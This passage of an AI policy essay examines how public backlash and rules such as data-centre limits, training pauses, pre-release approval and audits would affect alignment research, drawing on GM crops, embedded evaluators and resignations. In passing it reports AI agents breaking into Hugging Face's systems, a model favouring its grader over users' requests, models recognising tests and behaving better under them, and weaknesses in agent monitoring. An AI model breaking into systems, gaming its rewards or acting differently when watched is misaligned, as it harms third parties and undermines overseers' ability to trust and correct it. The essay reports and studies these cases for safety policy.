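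Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the article, credits early discussions that included critics and members of the public. A 2003 American law made such participation part of the national research programme. But Maynard helped lead the work on nanotechnology's risks, so he has a stake in the claim that it succeeded. Another explanation is that people had no obvious nanotechnology product to reject, since companies used the technology inside sunscreens, coatings and computer chips.

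Nanotechnology even had an event that could have triggered a backlash. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which turned out to contain no nanoparticles. No similar backlash followed, but mad cow disease contributed to the one against GM food despite being equally unrelated to it. This suggests that a trigger event matters mainly when people already distrust those in charge and campaigners are ready to act. Both conditions now hold for AI in the United States, so nanotechnology is more useful for showing what developers could have done earlier.

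### Technologies that societies held back

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also by Heninger, lists several technologies that societies resisted for a long time, including biological weapons, research on cooling the planet artificially, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Some opponents of a long AI pause believe it would need a worldwide police state. Heninger replies that ordinary regulation has held back other technologies for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on.

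Heninger also doubts that research simply moves when one country restricts it, because the skills, money and institutions behind it are hard to rebuild elsewhere. The evidence on GM crops partly supports this, since fewer than half of Europe's missing field trials probably moved to the United States. This weakens Leicht's forecast somewhat. But Heninger accepts that AI researchers can work remotely more easily than other scientists and that people can copy a finished model. China also has its own AI developers, so work there could continue without anyone moving. Countries can also break treaties in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a ban on biological weapons and kept developing them.

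A reader replying to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that AI pays off faster than nuclear power. A company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians would find restrictions harder to support. Heninger also concedes that most technologies face no ban. They are missing from the list because it covers only technologies that people resisted.

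### Why a few cases cannot give the odds

That kind of selection makes it impossible to estimate probabilities from famous cases. Suppose 200 new technologies appear and public opposition leads to strict limits on ten of them. A writer who studies five of those ten and one of the other 190 will find strict limits in five of six cases, or 83 percent, when the true share is 5 percent.

The cases also influenced one another. Friends of the Earth campaigned against nuclear power, GM crops and nanotechnology, and officials handled nanotechnology differently because of what had happened with GM crops. The three cases therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones would. We also can't test whether Europe would still have turned against GM food in the 1990s without mad cow disease.

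A single case can still show that something is possible and how it happened. The NewLeaf potato shows that activists can drive a legal product off the market, though not how often this happens. Hatz adds that comparisons between different technologies can still supply useful concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape California's SB 53, uses the history of seat belts, building codes and pesticides in this way. It also cautions that AI companies need not follow the path of the oil and tobacco companies it discusses.

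Several lessons from GM crops carry over to AI reasonably well:

- A trigger event need not match the technology's real risk.
- Campaigners win most easily where somebody can grant their demand at little cost.
- Countries with similar public opinion can adopt very different policies because of their voting rules and regulators.
- Restrictions can outlast the evidence that prompted them, as Kenya's import ban did.

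Other parts of the history are poor guides:

- Most experts reassured the public about GM food, while many AI experts are issuing the warnings.
- A country could keep GM crops out of its own fields, but it cannot protect itself from a dangerous AI model by refusing to build one.
- The losses from delaying a useful crop do not show whether delaying a frontier model would be a mistake.
- European regulators had years to revise their rules while the main crops stayed much the same.

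## How different restrictions would affect alignment research

Activists destroyed some of the trials studying the risks of GM crops, and American seed contracts kept scientists from testing crops already on sale. Alignment research could likewise suffer from public hostility and from companies that control what outsiders may study. Researchers need access to frontier models, computing power for experiments, skilled colleagues, money, and enough time before dangerous systems exist. A restriction that increases one of these can easily reduce another.

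### Who pays for the work and who does it

Much of the money for alignment research outside the companies comes from a few private donors. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, which is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field, according to a survey of funders on Manifund. In 2026 it announced $160 million for a single organisation, Resolution. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some researchers also take industry money. The research group FAR.AI's backers include a fund supported by the AI companies' trade body, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

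Funding is therefore probably not the main limit on alignment research now, but it could shrink quickly. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind another large funder of AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic. A backlash that lowered the value of AI companies could also reduce donations for research on their models.

Governments have started to pay more for alignment research. Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The funding is many times the size of Britain's alignment research fund. It came during a summer and autumn of alarm about AI, which fits the hope that a backlash brings public money. But the reputation of LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, may have mattered as much as public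 opinion.

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A reader objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the true number is higher. Those teams are small compared with the companies' other staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Neither count measures what share of alignment work happens inside the companies, but researchers there can use the newest models and far more computing power than those outside.

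### Embedded evaluators

Some outsiders gained much closer access to the strongest models in 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation, and can see the company's unpublished models and records.

METR's study of Anthropic is the fullest example so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

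METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose this. The public therefore learned METR's conclusion, but other researchers cannot check much of the evidence or build on it.

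The public still learned something new from the access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, called a factor above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

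In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Sam Altman had promised the same at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, and their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's attempts at tasks.
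- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will spend four months with a team of six studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.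 It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the assessments and that no standards for them exist yet.

Even limited access can improve safety. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

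Public alarm helped widen this access. Altman made the promise after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But evaluators already had some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers had shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning.

### Resignations and Bengio's call

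Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition for every frontier company spending too little on safety. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and told Time that colleagues were almost resigned to the AI race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

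On 8 October 2026 Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio argues that the companies' safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model, and that groups such as LawZero need researchers who put safety first. Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

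The effect on alignment research depends heavily on where people go when they leave AI companies. Benton moved to an organisation that works inside the companies, so the field lost little. But few such jobs exist, and a researcher who moved to Transluce in December would get six weeks of access to a handful of OpenAI's models. If many people left at once, the companies could go on training the same models with fewer staff looking for faults. A backlash could speed up departures by making AI companies embarrassing places to work, and the most worried employees may be the first to go. Bengio's advice would harm alignment research much less if outsiders had a legal right to the access they now have to negotiate.

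### Limits on data centres

The table gives the most likely effect of four kinds of rule on each thing researchers need. The entries are judgements, since nobody has yet tried most of these rules on frontier models.

| | Data centre limits | Pause on training | Approval before release | Disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Little change | No newer models, but longer with existing ones | Better just before release | Better, subject to redactions |
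| Computing power | Scarcer | More, unless companies cut spending | Slightly more for tests | Little change |
| Skilled staff | Little change | Some leave the field | Testing gains, basic research may lose | Auditing gains |
| Money | May fall with company values | May fall further | More for accepted tests | More for auditors |
| Time | Uncertain gain | Largest gain, if rivals also stop | Small gain | No direct gain |

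A company short of chips has to divide them among serving customers, training new models and doing research. Customers bring in revenue, and a better model attracts more of them, whereas most alignment experiments earn nothing in the short term. Limits on data centres could therefore reduce safety research by more than they slow the next model. Outside researchers are in an even weaker position because they partly depend on donated computing power. Anthropic supplied computing power to METR, and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's.

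The shortage would also matter more as AI models do more of the research, because an alignment team that uses models to design and run experiments needs chips for work that people used to do.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office did not mention an exemption for safety research when it announced the national moratorium bill. Lawmakers could exempt a public data centre reserved for universities and government testers, where AI developers would not control what ran on the chips. A wider exemption for any company building used for "safety computing" would be easy to abuse, because a company could use the same chips to run safety experiments and train commercial models.

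### A pause on training and Belrose's objection

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, made the best-known argument that a pause would hamper alignment research. Six months earlier, an open letter had called for a halt on systems stronger than GPT-4. Belrose argued that such a halt would force researchers to test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, and that what they learned might not apply to stronger ones. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Belrose noted, researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and mostly did theory or toy experiments. Belrose also considers alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, so alignment research may not flourish while governments restrict capabilities research.

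Belrose added that a pause could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips and ideas would pile up during the pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended, leaving little time to study intermediate models.

In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic doubted that alignment research needs larger models, since that would imply that any slowdown was harmful, even a well-enforced one. The critic agreed that a sudden jump in AI capabilities was more likely if governments removed all limits at once. That is a good reason to lift a pause in stages, but not to reject one. Someone replied that too few countries would join for a pause to work. *We're not ready*, another essay from 2023, favors a worldwide pause but is less sure that a partial one would be good.

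Events since then support what Belrose said about GPT-4. That model could not have carried out anything like the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers limited to it could not have studied such behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a more systematic example from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI. It found that as reinforcement learning went on, a model could increasingly favour what its grader would reward over what users had asked for. Researchers could hardly have found this without a model that had been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

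The same evidence weakens the argument against pausing now. Existing models can cheat, recognise tests and do research, and outsiders have studied very few of them in depth. Developers replace models so quickly that Apollo's four-month assessment may describe an outdated model by the time it is published. During a pause, evaluators could study a company's best model for a year and publish their findings while it was still the company's best.

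AI models may soon do most alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, argues that the amount of time they have for it would still matter, so a pause could still be useful. But a pause would also stop these automated researchers from improving.

AI Impacts expects that capital and talent would move to other industries during a long pause, and sees this as a benefit because it would slow the search for ways to train powerful models with fewer chips. Some alignment researchers would probably leave the field too, especially those paid by AI companies.

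A ban on training could also block alignment experiments directly. To find out whether a new method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train a model with it. A ban that applied only above some level of computing power would allow small experiments, but large ones would need an exemption. If Belrose is right that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, companies could easily abuse this exemption. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as alignment research and also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

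A research exemption from restrictions on AI training could be abused, as happened with whaling. The moratorium on commercial whaling that began in 1986 still let governments permit whaling for science. Japan killed thousands of whales under such permits and sold the meat, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. An AI exemption would be harder to abuse if an independent body approved each experiment in advance and the company could not sell the resulting model or use it for anything else.

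### Approval before release

Approval before release, like a condition of sale, comes too late for dangers that arise while only the company is using a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how well the company monitors its agents, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

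Approvals would also take up scarce staff. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question. Suppose that five developers each released four models a year, and that every approval required ten studies of that size. The work would occupy about 120 people full time, or a fifth of the 600 technical staff counted in 2025. Steady demand would eventually attract new people, but in the first years many testers would have to come from other safety research.

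A useful exemption would let companies share unapproved models with outside researchers. If the law counted sharing as a release, the people most likely to find a fault would have to wait until the regulator had approved the model. A company could abuse the exemption by calling thousands of paying customers "research partners". To prevent this, lawmakers could limit the number of people with access and ban companies from charging them.

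### Disclosure and audits

Rules on disclosure and audits would help outside researchers most directly and hinder them least. Evaluators now negotiate separately with each company over what they may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. A law could set these terms for everyone, and it would still apply if a company's leaders lost interest in outside evaluation.

The exemption for redactions needs close scrutiny. Some details could help criminals or speed up a rival's research, but a company could also cite these risks to hide embarrassing results. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive Transluce's full report, including anything removed from the public version. A law could also require companies to send such reports to a government agency, so that someone outside the company could judge whether the redactions were fair.

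Auditors also need funding. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. METR can afford to refuse the companies' money for now because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors may not want to fund compulsory audits of large companies every year. Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. A levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditors, would avoid most of this problem.

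Benton thinks disclosure has to come before restraint, because the public will not demand restraint while it cannot see what the companies are building. But disclosure does not slow development by itself. Benton points out that companies that agreed to slow down together could be sued under antitrust law. An exemption for safety agreements would remove this obstacle, but companies could use it to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. Regulators could reduce this risk by approving each agreement and publishing its terms.

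### More time against slower research

A restriction that delays dangerous systems can still reduce the total amount of alignment research if it slows researchers too much. A simple model illustrates when the slowdown would outweigh the delay, but its numbers are not forecasts.

Suppose dangerous systems would arrive after a time *T*, and a backlash delays them by *D*. It also cuts the rate of alignment research by a fraction *f* for the whole period. Without the backlash, total research is *T* multiplied by the normal rate. With it, the total is (1 − *f*) × (*T* + *D*) multiplied by the same rate. The second total is larger only if

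*D*/*T* > *f*/(1 − *f*).

If *T* is four years and *f* is 25 percent, the right-hand side is one third, so the delay must exceed 16 months. The required delay rises much faster than the damage to research.

| Cut in the research rate | Delay needed when *T* is four years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 months |
| 25% | 16 months |
| 50% | 4 years |
| 75% | 12 years |

Rules that help researchers can advance alignment research even if they don't delay AI development. If audits and better access raised the research rate by 10 percent, researchers would gain the equivalent of almost five months of work at the normal rate over four years.

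The pace of AI development matters too. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. If progress that once took four years now takes two, a rule that restored the old pace would double the time available for alignment research. The total amount of alignment research would then rise unless the rule also cut the rate of that research by half or more. Benton suggests more modestly that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win.

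The model leaves out differences in research quality, the staff and money that might not return after a pause, and the possibility that developers elsewhere keep going. Its biggest omission is Belrose's point that research on later models may be worth more.

Suppose each year's research is worth twice as much as the previous year's because the models being studied are more like the dangerous ones. Four years without a pause are then worth 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. A two-year pause at the start, during which researchers work at 75 percent of the normal rate on today's models, adds only 1.5. If developers then catch up quickly and cut the final, most valuable year in half, the total is 1.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12.5. The total is lower than without the pause, even though researchers have 18 more months and do more work.

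The same pause would add 12 instead of 1.5 if it came just before the dangerous systems arrived, because researchers would spend it on the most relevant models. That favours a late pause over an early one, provided somebody can tell when the last year before those systems has begun. Companies would see the signs first, and without disclosure rules they could keep them private.
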